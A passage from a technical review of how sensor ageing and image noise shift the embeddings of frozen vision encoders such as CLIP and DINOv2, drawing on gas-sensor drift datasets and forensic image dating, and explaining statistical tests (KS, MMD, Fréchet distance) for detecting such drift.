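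| Severity $s$ | $Z^2$ | Variance between classes | Variance within classes | Squared length of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 70 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Each row's last three entries add up to 1, apart from rounding, because every embedding has length 1. Any increase in the average's share of that total therefore comes with an equal decrease in the share of the spread around it. In this model, the collapse and the shift of the average are two descriptions of the same change.

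In the model, purely random corruption ($\delta = 0$) would raise the variance within classes from 0.67 to 0.75 at severity 1. In the experiments the variance fell, even for Gaussian noise. This suggests that random pixel noise adds a shared component to the embeddings, as it would with a curved encoder.

The theorem does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. A head that used only the class part would classify every image correctly at any severity, because scaling $\mu$ down does not change its sign. Accuracy can fall only if the head also responds to the shift or the noise, or if the corruption damages the class part itself, which the theorem assumes does not happen.

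Bao and colleagues also compared the variances with accuracy across 76 settings (15 corruptions at five severities each, plus the clean images). The variance between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. In two other collections, the correlation was 0.95 (CIFAR-10-C) and 0.93 (ImageNet-C). Severity drives both quantities, which weakens these correlations as evidence that one affects the other. The variance within classes also had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy, even though tighter classes should make classification easier. Mint, their method for adapting CLIP during use, provides better evidence of a causal link because it raises the variance between classes and accuracy together.

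The small size of the images probably exaggerates the effect. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging them to CLIP's typical input size of 224 by 224 turns each noisy pixel into a blotch seven pixels wide. Noise from a camera with millions of pixels is much finer, and shrinking the frame to the model's input size averages some of it away.

Noise also crowded the embeddings of larger photographs in a test that used a different measure. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) measured the uniformity loss of embeddings from another version of CLIP. This loss is low when embeddings spread evenly over the sphere and high when they crowd together. It rose from 0.513 on clean ImageNet photographs to 0.855 with Gaussian noise, the highest value among 15 corruptions, while accuracy fell from 67% to 6%. All three types of noise tested crowded the embeddings more than any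 blur, weather effect or compression did.

Accuracy can also fall with little crowding. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, accuracy was only 33%, but the uniformity loss was 0.538, close to the clean value.

### How far a single image moves

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the embedding of a single image moves as the image's quality changes. They tested four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on 142 million images without labels. They altered each image in nine ways, including compression, blur, frost and Gaussian noise, at five strengths each.

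The cosine measure is $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the largest angle between the embeddings of any two versions of an image. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions. Both measures range from 0, when the embeddings don't move, to 1.

For two embeddings with a cosine of 0.9, the cosine measure is 0.05. The points are 0.45 apart, and the DivergenceRadius is half that distance, about 0.22. With more points, the two measures can rank images differently. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 have cosines of −0.5, which gives a cosine measure of 0.75, but the smallest ball around them has the maximum radius of 1. Liu and colleagues argue that a good measure should reach its maximum in this case, and DivergenceRadius is the only one of their measures that does.

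Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10 reduced accuracy moderately:

| Photographs | Encoder | Accuracy on originals | Average accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | CLIP | 68.4% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | DINOv2 | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Food101 (101 dishes) | CLIP | 92.0% | 86.6% |
| Food101 (101 dishes) | DINOv2 | 94.1% | 89.7% |

In a test of distance estimation from images, the same noise raised the typical error only from 0.35 to 0.37. Blur was often worse. Glass blur, which distorts an image as frosted glass would, lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4 percentage points. Mild noise also had little effect in *SwordBench* (2026). Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy only from the third of five severity levels, and shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light, only from the fourth.

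The type of encoder also matters. A ResNet slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts it into patches and combines information from all of them. In two comparisons between CLIP models, the transformer's embeddings moved less than the ResNet's under all nine perturbations. But the pairs were only roughly matched in size (86 million parameters for the transformer against 38 million for the ResNet, and 304 million against 420 million), and all four models came from the CLIP family. Size had no consistent effect. Embeddings from the larger CLIP models generally moved more than those from the smaller ones, while embeddings from the larger DINOv2 model moved less.

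No encoder was the most stable under every type of degradation. DINOv2 moved less than a CLIP transformer of the same size under Gaussian noise and under compression, where the average radius was 0.038 against 0.084. But DINOv2 moved more when the image was out of focus, at 0.146 against 0.108. *Align & Invert* (Sfountouris, Daras and Giampouras, 2025) nevertheless describes DINOv2's features as stable under blur and low resolution. It uses the features to guide the reconstruction of damaged images, which requires only that they stay close enough to steer the reconstruction in the right direction. A monitor that compares thousands of embeddings could detect much smaller changes.

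Larger movements went with larger losses of accuracy. Across the nine perturbations, the average loss correlated with the two measures at 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset and classifier. Accuracy also fell almost linearly as an image's radius grew. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to half of the test images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half, with small errors. Both halves came from the same dataset and contained the same perturbations, so the test does not show that the line would hold for a new camera or a new kind of noise. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found that, in other settings, a model's internal representations can move a long way while its answers stay the same.

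DivergenceRadius also does not measure direction. Noise that moves every image's embedding by 0.1 in the same direction moves the centre of the embeddings by 0.1, while noise that moves each embedding by 0.1 in a random direction leaves the centre almost where it was. The average radius can be the same in both cases, so it cannot predict what a monitor that tracks the centre would detect.

### Early and late layers

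Noise seems to move the embeddings in an encoder's early layers more than those in its later layers. *PixIE* (Lin, Huang et al., 2026) compared dark images with clean, well-lit versions of the same scenes in a 12-layer DINOv3 encoder. It separated the effect of noise from that of darkness by adding a third version, the dark image brightened to match the clean one. For both effects, the embeddings of the compared images became more similar with depth, so the later layers seem to filter out part of the noise. But the comparison has no baseline of unrelated images. If their embeddings also become more similar with depth, some of the rise has nothing to do with noise.

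A stable layer is not always the most useful one. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports results from simple classifiers trained on each layer of a vision transformer. The last layer worked well on images similar to the training data, but intermediate layers became increasingly useful as the images differed more from that data. Speckle noise was the hardest case. Even after fine-tuning, the model reached only 89.6% on speckled images, compared with 99.0% on the ordinary photographs of CIFAR-10.

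These findings are compatible. A late layer can be stable because it has discarded fine detail, including detail that a classifier needs when an image is noisy. For the camera at the crossing, an early layer would probably be more sensitive to a change in the sensor, but the layer that feeds the head better indicates whether the change reaches the model's output.

### Traces of the camera in the embedding

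Real cameras also affect embeddings. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether a photograph's embedding reveals which camera took it. They collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the camera details stored in each file, and ran the photographs through 47 encoders without retraining any encoder.

People may photograph different subjects with different cameras, so a classifier could identify the camera from the scene. To prevent this, the researchers blacked out the central 95% of each image. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, this leaves a border about three pixels wide, too little for the encoders to recognise objects. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the manufacturer from the embedding, using photos from different photographers for training and testing.

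Guessing among nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Every vision-language model (an encoder trained on images with text, like CLIP) had an accuracy above 20%, and some passed 30%. Some encoders trained on labelled images stayed below 20%, and no encoder trained on images alone passed 30%. The embeddings also predicted exposure time, aperture, ISO and focal length better than chance. An accuracy of 30% is unreliable for a single photograph, but a monitor pools thousands of frames, so even a weak trace of the camera could noticeably shift the cloud of embeddings after a change of camera.

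The neighbour test used whole images and checked whether each photograph's most similar photographs came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). If the two types were equally common and camera type had no influence on similarity, about half of the neighbours would match.

| Encoder | Training | Share of the 10 nearest neighbours from the same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with text | 70.0% |
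| SigLIP | Images with text | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 | Images alone | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt | Labelled images | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 54.1% |
| ViT | Labelled images | 53.1% |

Differences in subject matter may explain part of these figures, because people photograph different things with phones. A second collection controls for this with 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene from the same angle, one taken with a smartphone and the other with an older digital camera. Each encoder had to find a photograph's partner among other images. All encoders did worse when those other images came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder that was nearly perfect otherwise fell below 85%.

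Ramos and colleagues attribute the strong traces in vision-language models to their training. Developers of encoders that learn from images alone usually alter the training pictures heavily, for example by changing colours or adding blur, and train the encoder to give all versions of a picture similar embeddings, so it learns to ignore such differences. CLIP is trained without these alterations. To test their explanation, the researchers trained a CLIP-type model with and without the alterations. Adding them greatly reduced the traces of compression, sharpening and resizing, but reduced those of the camera and its settings less consistently. SigLIP is also trained without heavy alterations, yet it retains fewer traces of compression than other vision-language models. The researchers say they are not certain why.

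In the same study, vision-language models could be used to identify how an ImageNet photograph had been compressed, sharpened or resized with more than 80% accuracy, even though the differences were often invisible to the eye. But nearest-neighbour classification became only slightly less accurate when all the reference images were processed one way and the test image another. Accuracy fell much more when the only reference images processed like the test image belonged to the wrong class. A firmware update that changes every frame in the same way could therefore cause clear embedding drift but little harm.

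An additional test, closer to sensor noise, used ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed with different camera settings, including ISO values from 200 to 12,800. The ISO setting could be predicted well above chance from the embeddings of all kinds of encoders. But a higher ISO can also brighten the picture, so the predictions may not depend on noise alone.

### From photo collections to one camera

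All these experiments compare conditions at one moment, and most add synthetic noise generated anew for each image, which imitates stronger grain but not a fixed pattern. The noise levels are also hard to translate into years of service. A standard deviation of 0.10 is about 25 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. A camera at high gain on a dark night might come close to this, but the hot pixels expected after ten years would add far less noise to the frame as a whole.

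Photo collections may understate the problem in another respect. Their images show subjects as different as dogs and desserts, so their embeddings lie far apart. Frames from a fixed street camera all show the same scene, so their embeddings probably form a much tighter cloud. If those embeddings lie 0.2 from their centre on average, a shift of 0.1 is half the average distance. In a varied collection where the average distance is 0.8, the same shift is only an eighth of that distance and is harder to detect.

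The Flickr collection of real photographs spans almost 25 years, but Ramos and colleagues compared makes, models and settings rather than following individual cameras as they aged.

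## What has been measured over months and years

The clearest long record of sensor drift comes from gas sensors. Between January 2008 and February 2011, Alexander Vergara and colleagues in San Diego made 13,910 measurements of six gases with the same 16 sensors. The data are public in the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013). Each sensor has a heated metal-oxide film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with it. Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen note in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift* (2020) that these reactions alter the sensor irreversibly, so it ages with use.

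### Three years with the same 16 sensors

*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes sensors kept in a sealed 60-millilitre chamber. For each measurement, a computer-controlled system passed clean air over them for 50 seconds, added one gas for 100 seconds and flushed the chamber for 200 seconds. The system injected the gases in random order, and the heater voltage and air flow stayed the same for three years. A fixed formula turned each sensor's response into eight numbers, two for its size and six for how it rose and fell, giving 128 numbers per measurement across all the sensors.

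Like a frozen encoder, the formula always turns the same sensor response into the same 128 numbers, although these numbers are not embeddings because no model learned them. If 100 parts per million of ethanol give different numbers in year three than in year one, the sensors have probably changed. A street camera can't be tested this way because the same scene never comes back exactly.

The record mixes sensor drift with other changes. The researchers grouped the measurements into ten chronological batches, and the share of each gas varies between them. Ammonia makes up 16% of the first batch and 43% of the second, and toluene is missing from batches 3 to 5. The concentrations also vary, and experimental errors made some of them too low, mainly in batch 7. When *Cross-Domain Active Learning for Electronic Nose Drift Compensation* plotted the batches in two dimensions, the distribution of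 points changed considerably from one batch to the next. Some of that change must come from the different mix of gases, just as some of the drift at a pedestrian crossing comes from changes in the street.

### Early classifiers on later batches

Classifiers trained on early batches do worse on later ones. Liu and Tang (2013), in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, trained one classifier on each of the first five batches, combined their votes with fixed weights and tested the combination on the last five. It did nearly as well as the best possible weighting of the same classifiers on the earliest test batches, but fell behind as the time between training and test batches grew.

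Warner and colleagues trained 30 small neural networks on each batch separately and tested each network on all ten batches. Accuracy fell as the distance between the training and test batches grew. They counted distance to both earlier and later batches, which makes it less likely that accuracy fell only because later batches are harder.

Retraining reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In another experiment, Warner and colleagues trained a network on every batch before the one they tested. They left out toluene, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

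| Test batch | Months | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–13 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 97.4% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 95.9% |
| 7 | 21 | 79.2% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 83.9% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 89.6% |
| 10 | 36 | 73.7% |

The lowest accuracy came in batch 10, recorded six months after the last of the training data. Yet accuracy also dropped in batch 7, which followed its training data directly, and it recovered afterwards. Similarly, Liu and Tang found that a classifier trained only on the previous batch usually did worse than a well-weighted combination of older ones. If the sensors had moved steadily in one direction, the most recent data should have been the best guide. (Some batches are also small. Batch 4 has only 161 measurements.)

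Both studies measured accuracy but neither compared embeddings, so they link sensor drift to classifier failure without showing how the embeddings changed.

### Naming a gas before its release

In 2013, Vergara and different colleagues published a second dataset, recorded over 16 months with 72 sensors and ten gases in a wind tunnel. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues found a serious flaw in it, which they described in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021). The times in the file names showed that the experimenters had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. Because the sensors' resting level drifted, it could be used to infer roughly when a measurement was made, and therefore which gas was present.

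A simple linear classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each recording, 20 seconds before any gas was released. Subtracting the starting level, a standard correction for drift, reduced accuracy to chance at the start of the recording. Five seconds later, still before any gas was released, accuracy was clearly above chance again, because how the level moved within a recording had also changed over the months. Accuracy with the corrected readings was just over 60% on the part of the data with the least drift, which covers three gases. At least 17 publications had used the dataset to test gas classifiers, and Dennler and colleagues conclude that the accuracies they reported are very likely too high.

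This criticism does not apply directly to the ten-batch record, where the gases came in random order. But nobody can run the same check on that record, because it lacks the readings from before each injection. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) point out in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* that it contains only computed features, not raw signals.

In the wind tunnel, the sensors near the centre line, where the gas was most concentrated, drifted the most. This suggests that exposure to the gas they measure contributes to the drift, so two identical sensors can age at different rates.

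Wörner and colleagues recorded a new dataset with a commercial instrument of 62 sensors. On 39 days over 12 months, they measured three substances in the same order each day, so readings from different days can be compared directly. Each sensor's reading in clean air varied by 0.4% to 1.2% of its average within a day and by 26% to 41% over the year, at least 20 times as much. Daily and yearly variation were almost uncorrelated across sensors (−0.08), so an operator could not identify the sensors that drift most from how much they fluctuate in a day. Ageing may not explain all of the yearly variation, since the chamber's temperature ranged from 38 to 43°C and its humidity from 70% to 82%. The data are difficult to classify: in *LDAC-Net* (2026), four standard networks reached accuracies of 43% to 59% on the raw signals, and a network designed to resist drift reached 71%.

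Drift can also slow down. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* followed one instrument from 2009 to 2017. Its typical resistance drifted for years before stabilising, and also varied in yearly and daily cycles. For such a sensor, a reference window from the first months would go out of date faster than one from later years.

### A limit on how much the error can vary

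A large drift in the readings can be harmless if the model hardly responds to it. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, turns this idea into a mathematical bound for a frozen model. Let $X_t$ be the model's input at time $t$, and let $r(t)$ be the model's risk, which is its average loss at that time. If the deployment has length $T$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \le \left(\frac{\beta T}{\pi}\right)^2 \times \text{average of } \|J_f(X_t)\,\dot{X}_t\|^2$$

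The variance is over time, and the average is over both time and inputs. The velocity $\dot{X}_t$ gives the speed and direction in which the input moves. Here $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the model's output, or score, instead of the embedding. The product of $J_f$ and $\dot{X}_t$ is the rate at which the score changes because the input moves.

The proof uses the Wirtinger inequality, which limits the variance of $r$ to $(T/\pi)^2$ times the average of its squared rate of change, so a quantity that changes slowly stays close to its average. Because the model is frozen, its risk changes only when the inputs change, and the chain rule expresses that change through $\dot{X}_t$. Landers assumes that the loss changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the score. Substituting this into the Wirtinger inequality gives the bound.

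Suppose a model's score is $3x_1$ and ignores a second reading, $x_2$. If ageing moves only $x_2$, even by 10 units a year, the score stays the same and the bound is zero. If ageing instead moves $x_1$ by 0.1 a year, the score changes by 0.3 a year, and with $\beta = 1$ the variance of the risk over five years can be at most $5^2 \times 0.3^2/\pi^2 \approx 0.23$. A risk that rose steadily by the full 0.3 a year would have a variance of $1.5^2/12 \approx 0.19$, so the bound is fairly tight here.

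The bound requires each input to move along a continuous path at a speed that is not too extreme. This condition fits a slowly ageing film but not a replaced camera or a firmware update, where the readings jump. The loss must also change smoothly enough along the path for the chain rule to apply.

The assumption about $\beta$ is the most demanding. It holds, for example, when the loss compares the score with a fixed target. It can fail when the probability of each correct answer depends on the input, because the loss can then change even if the score does not. Landers added a second term to the bound for this case and tested both versions in a simulation. The models' scores barely responded to the drift, but their risk still varied. The simple bound failed in all 400 such runs, while the extended bound held.

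Even when the bound holds, it limits only the variance of the risk over time, so a model can meet it with a risk that is high but constant.

### Training a model to ignore the expected drift

If engineers know the likely direction of drift, they can train a model to respond less to it. Landers calls his method drift-aligned tangent regularization. It adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

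$$\lambda_\parallel S_\parallel + \lambda_\perp S_\perp$$

$S_\parallel$ measures how sensitive the model is along the expected drift directions. It is the sum of the squared entries of $J_f V$, averaged over the training inputs, where the columns of $V$ are those directions. $S_\perp$ measures the model's sensitivity along all directions perpendicular to them. The weights $\lambda_\parallel$ and $\lambda_\perp$ set how strongly training reduces each.

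Landers tested the method on the ten-batch gas record, again without toluene. He trained a network on batches 1 and 2 (1,610 measurements), used batches 3 to 5 (1,944) to choose the settings, then froze the network and tested it on batches 6 to 10 (8,523), which cover months 17 to 36. To find the drift directions, he took the first five batches, removed the part of each of the 128 features that the gas and its concentration explained, and averaged the remainder within each batch. The four differences between consecutive averages span a four-dimensional subspace.

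The table gives averages over ten training runs with different random seeds. The second row also averages over ten randomly chosen sets of four directions, which served as controls.

| Penalty | $\lambda_\parallel$ | $\lambda_\perp$ | Average loss | Variance of loss between batches | Loss in month 36 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.15 | 0.65 | 3.01 | 57.6% |
| Four random directions | – | – | 2.12 | 0.62 | 2.96 | 57.4% |
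| Four drift directions | 1 | 0 | 1.24 | 0.34 | 1.95 | 68.0% |
| All directions equally | 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 50.3% |
| Mostly drift directions, chosen for low loss | 3 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.49 | 66.0% |
| Mostly drift directions, chosen for stability | 10 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 60.0% |

The loss is cross-entropy, which is highest for confident mistakes. A model that always gave each of the five gases a probability of 20% would have a loss of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. The ordinary network had a higher loss than that even though it identified the right gas 58% of the time, which means many of its mistakes must have been confident. An operator who relied on the model's confidence would have had little warning of them.

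Penalising the four drift directions gave better results on every measure than penalising any of the ten random sets of four. Penalising only one drift direction gave a loss of 2.16, no better than ordinary training, while penalising two gave 1.45 and three gave 1.33. However, the random sets are a weak control. Four random directions out of 128 capture on average only about 3% of the squared length of any particular drift, so penalising them is almost the same as penalising nothing. A stronger control would be to penalise the four directions in which the readings vary most, whatever the cause.

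The equal penalty produced the steadiest loss but the lowest accuracy, which shows the bound's limitation in practice. The mixed penalties are a compromise, but the one chosen for low loss recognised acetaldehyde only 7.3% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the one chosen for stability.

Misjudging the direction of the drift can undo the benefit. In a simulation with a single drift direction, an error of 20 degrees raised the variance of the risk by 39%, and a direction at right angles to the true one raised it about thirtyfold. The gas experiment avoided this partly because the gases and concentrations in the calibration data were known. Landers also used data from five gas sensors in an Italian city, where nobody controlled the gases. With directions estimated before deployment, the method reduced the average error in seven of ten runs but made the error steadier in only four.

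The ten runs on the gas record show that the result does not depend on random variation in training. They all use the same 16 sensors, so they do not show whether it would hold for another array. Landers measured inputs and losses rather than embeddings, but the same mathematics would apply if $X_t$ were the embedding and $f$ the head.

### Photographs that seem to reveal a sensor's age

For cameras, the longest records come from forensic researchers who try to tell when a photograph was taken. Some of their methods can detect sensor ageing in ordinary photographs, though these methods are designed to look for it. Jöchl and Uhl describe one by Fridrich and Goljan that estimates which of a sensor's defective pixels had already failed when a picture was taken. On photographs from three cameras, covering between 649 and 1,411 days, its average error in estimating the date was 77 to 140 days.

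One neural network sorted photographs from a single camera into five periods with an accuracy of up to 88%. Jöchl and Uhl now think that this network and their own mostly recognised the scenes, although they once suggested that theirs had found unknown signs of sensor ageing. Photographs from the same month tend to share places, weather and vegetation, so a network can date them without any information about the sensor. They call this content bias. It is the reverse of the problem in the wind tunnel, where the gas could be identified from the date.

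Researchers tested whether a network dates photographs by their hot pixels by averaging all the photographs from one period. Averaging blurs the scenes together but leaves hot pixels in place, so a network that relied on them should date the average image as well as it dates single photographs. The researchers also applied this test to a simpler method, which supposedly used defective pixels to sort pictures from ten cameras into five periods. Their partial reconstruction of the method was right 43% of the time on single photographs but only 25% on the averages; guessing would be right 20% of the time. It did just as well on a blank image of the average colour, which contains no defects. Filtering the defects out of the photographs made no clear difference. The method also implied 4,500 defective pixels within 40 weeks, far more than the known rate of growth allows.

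Keeping the scene constant is difficult. Jöchl and Uhl photographed the same objects and backgrounds in two sessions four months apart, and their network classified the images by session almost perfectly for two of three cameras. A map of the image regions that most influenced the network highlighted a small piece of wood at the edge of the picture. The camera had tilted slightly on its mount between the sessions, bringing more of the wood into view. A similar tilt at the crossing would shift the embeddings even if the sensor had not changed.

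Another check is to test the network on a different camera, since each sensor has its hot pixels in different places. Jöchl and Uhl (2024), in *Device (In)Dependence of Deep Learning-based Image Age Approximation*, trained a network on each of 14 cameras and tested it on the others. Three of the networks did at least as well on a second camera of the same model as on the camera they were trained on, probably because the two cameras had photographed the same places at about the same times. Networks trained on three other cameras mostly failed on cameras they weren't trained on. Learning one sensor's defects would explain those failures, but so could the fact that the cameras' owners had photographed different things.

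In one case a network did detect a change in the device. It distinguished palm prints from two scanning dates about five years apart with 100% accuracy. Jöchl and Uhl found small white spots in the images, probably from dust or dirt on the scanner's glass. When they blacked out everything except the areas with spots, accuracy stayed at or near 100%. Most of the image blocks in this test showed only black background, so there was little other content to interfere with detection. The network was also trained to tell the two dates apart, so the result does not show how far dust would move the embeddings of a model trained to find pedestrians.

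### The missing measurement for cameras

None of these studies passed images from one ageing camera through one frozen encoder and measured how the embeddings changed. The harbour footage in *Seasons in Drift* comes closest, but it yielded only detection scores, and changes in the camera cannot be separated from changes in the scene. The study of optical, capacitive and thermal fingerprint scanners that spent 127 days travelling by air comes nearer to testing the sensor alone. But the researchers looked only for pixel defects, so they would have missed a small change across the whole image.

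Data from the eight cameras on which Jöchl and Uhl checked the growth of hot pixels could fill part of the gap. In each of the three sessions, they photographed darkness and evenly lit surfaces, and from these pictures they estimated each camera's noise and defects. They can add these to the same computer-generated street scenes, so that only the age of the sensor differs. They used the resulting images to test dating methods, but anyone could run them through a frozen encoder and compare the embeddings from the three dates. The evenly lit pictures do contain some content, and 17 months is short compared with a camera's service life. Temperature differences between the dark pictures could also make a sensor look older or younger than it is.

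## Comparing two sets of embeddings

Two batches of embeddings from the same camera never match exactly, even if the street and the sensor haven't changed, because each batch is a sample of the frames the camera could have recorded. A two-sample test measures the difference between two batches and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets out the procedure that most later studies follow, which is to reduce each input to a short list of numbers and then apply a standard statistical test to the two sets of lists.

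### One batch test, step by step

To compare this April with last April, the operator of the crossing chooses a layer, usually the one that feeds the head, then averages its patch embeddings to get 768 numbers per frame.

Next, the operator picks the windows, say 500 frames from each April. Both should cover the same hours and similar weather, because the test responds to any difference in how the frames were picked. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, using product data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. One of their tests raised an alarm on every batch, altered or not. They attribute this to columns of ID numbers, which differed between the two samples because of how they had sampled the data.

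The frames should also be spaced out in time. If a pedestrian waits for ten seconds in front of a camera that records 25 frames a second, the resulting 250 nearly identical frames give the operator little more information than one frame would. Rabanser and colleagues left such correlated streams to future work.

The third step uses principal component analysis (PCA) to shorten each embedding, for example from 768 numbers to 32. PCA finds the directions in which embeddings vary most and keeps only each embedding's position along them. The operator should compute these directions from a separate set of frames, since directions fitted to one window describe that window better than the other and could make the two appear to differ even without drift.

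The operator then computes a distance between the windows and checks it with a permutation test. This means pooling the 1,000 embeddings, shuffling them, dealing them into two new groups of 500 and computing the distance again. The date plays no role in the shuffled groups, so their distances show what chance produces. If $T$ of $B$ shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

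$$p = \frac{T+1}{B+1}$$

*AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper et al., 2022) notes that without the added 1, the test would raise too many false alarms. If 19 of 999 shuffles reach the observed distance, $p$ is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. An operator who raises an alarm whenever $p$ is below 0.05 will get a false alarm in about one test in 20, so a monitor that repeats the test every day needs further safeguards.

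Some tests have a formula for the p-value and need no shuffling, but the formula can fail on real embeddings. When Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) compared embeddings of human and GPT-4 texts in *ASK-NN*, the formula for their test did not reliably keep the false alarm rate at 5%, while shuffling did.

### Distances between two windows

Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the reference embeddings and $q_1,\dots,q_m$ the monitoring embeddings, with means $\bar r$ and $\bar q$. The simplest measure of drift is the distance between the means, $\|\bar r-\bar q\|$. It doesn't measure changes in the shape or width of the cloud of embeddings.

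The Fréchet distance adds the spread. Its square is

$$\|\bar r-\bar q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_q-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_q)^{1/2}\right)$$

where the covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_q$ record how much each number varies and how pairs of numbers vary together. For a single number with standard deviations $s_r$ and $s_q$, this reduces to $(\bar r-\bar q)^2+(s_r-s_q)^2$. The measure cannot distinguish one cloud from two clusters with the same mean and covariance. It also needs many frames: a covariance matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct entries, which 500 frames estimate poorly.

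The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test looks at one dimension at a time. Let $F_k(z)$ and $G_k(z)$ be the shares of reference and monitoring embeddings whose $k$-th number is at most $z$. The test uses the largest gap between them,

$$Z_k = \sup_z |F_k(z)-G_k(z)|$$

Testing $K$ dimensions gives $K$ chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. For 768 dimensions and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is 0.000065.

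Testing each dimension separately can miss a change in how dimensions relate. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a monitoring toolkit, gives the example of sensor noise that was independent across channels and becomes correlated. If two dimensions are each 1 or −1 half the time and begin to match in every frame, the distribution of each one stays the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity, such as $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2)$. This equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $h$. The estimate is

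$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(r_i,r_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(q_i,q_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(r_i,q_j)$$

or the average similarity within each window minus twice the average similarity between them. Two windows of 10,000 frames contain about 200 million pairs, so Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD only up to 1,000. Pullu and colleagues used an approximation that replaces the pairs with averages of random wave functions. It took 2.7 seconds for a batch of 2.75 million rows.

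The last option is to train a classifier to tell the two windows apart. It trains on half of each window and labels the other half. If the windows come from the same distribution, it should be right about 50% of the time, and a binomial test checks whether its accuracy differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. It is better to keep the classifier's scores than to reduce them to yes-or-no answers. In Kübler and colleagues' benchmark, which covered many kinds of shift, comparing average scores detected 67% of shifts with 1,000 images, while yes-or-no answers from the same kind of classifier detected 59%.

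### A small shift in the mean and a large change in spread

In a one-dimensional example, the embedding follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference window. Noise moves the mean to 0.1 and raises the standard deviation to 2. The table compares the true value of each measure with the value that triggers an alarm at the 5% level, with 100 frames per window.

| Measure | True value | Needed for an alarm | Notices the change? |
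|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0.10 | 0.44 | No |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 1.01 | about 0.3 | Yes |
| KS gap | 0.18 | 0.19 | About half the time |
| MMD² with width 1 | 0.095 | about 0.02 | Yes |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 66% | 61% | Usually |

A test based on the distance between means would need about 1,900 frames per window for a 50% chance of detecting the drift. Nearly all of the Fréchet distance comes from the difference in spread between the two sets.

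The KS test is poor at detecting a wider distribution because widening creates two moderate gaps between the cumulative distributions, 0.18 on the right and 0.15 on the left, and the test uses only the larger. The Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared gaps at all data points. DataEval recommends it for gradual sensor ageing but gives no experiment to support this. If the number were one of 768 being tested, the Bonferroni correction would raise the window needed for a 50% chance of an alarm from about 120 frames to about 330.

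The noisy window has more values both below −1.4 and above 1.3, so the classifier must learn two boundaries to reach 66% accuracy. With a single boundary, its accuracy is at most 59% and it usually raises no alarm. A linear classifier can therefore miss a change in spread that a more flexible one detects.

### Gaussian noise on small images

Rabanser and colleagues tested their procedure on small images of handwritten digits from MNIST and of objects and animals from CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, to 10%, 50% or all of the test images. They then compared each test set with clean images, repeating each comparison on five random splits.

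The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method detected the noise. One method applied KS tests to the output probabilities of a trained classifier. The other applied MMD to 32 numbers from an encoder with random, untrained weights.

| Noise | KS on outputs, 100 images | KS on outputs, 1,000 | KS on outputs, 10,000 | MMD on untrained encoder, 100 | MMD on untrained encoder, 1,000 |
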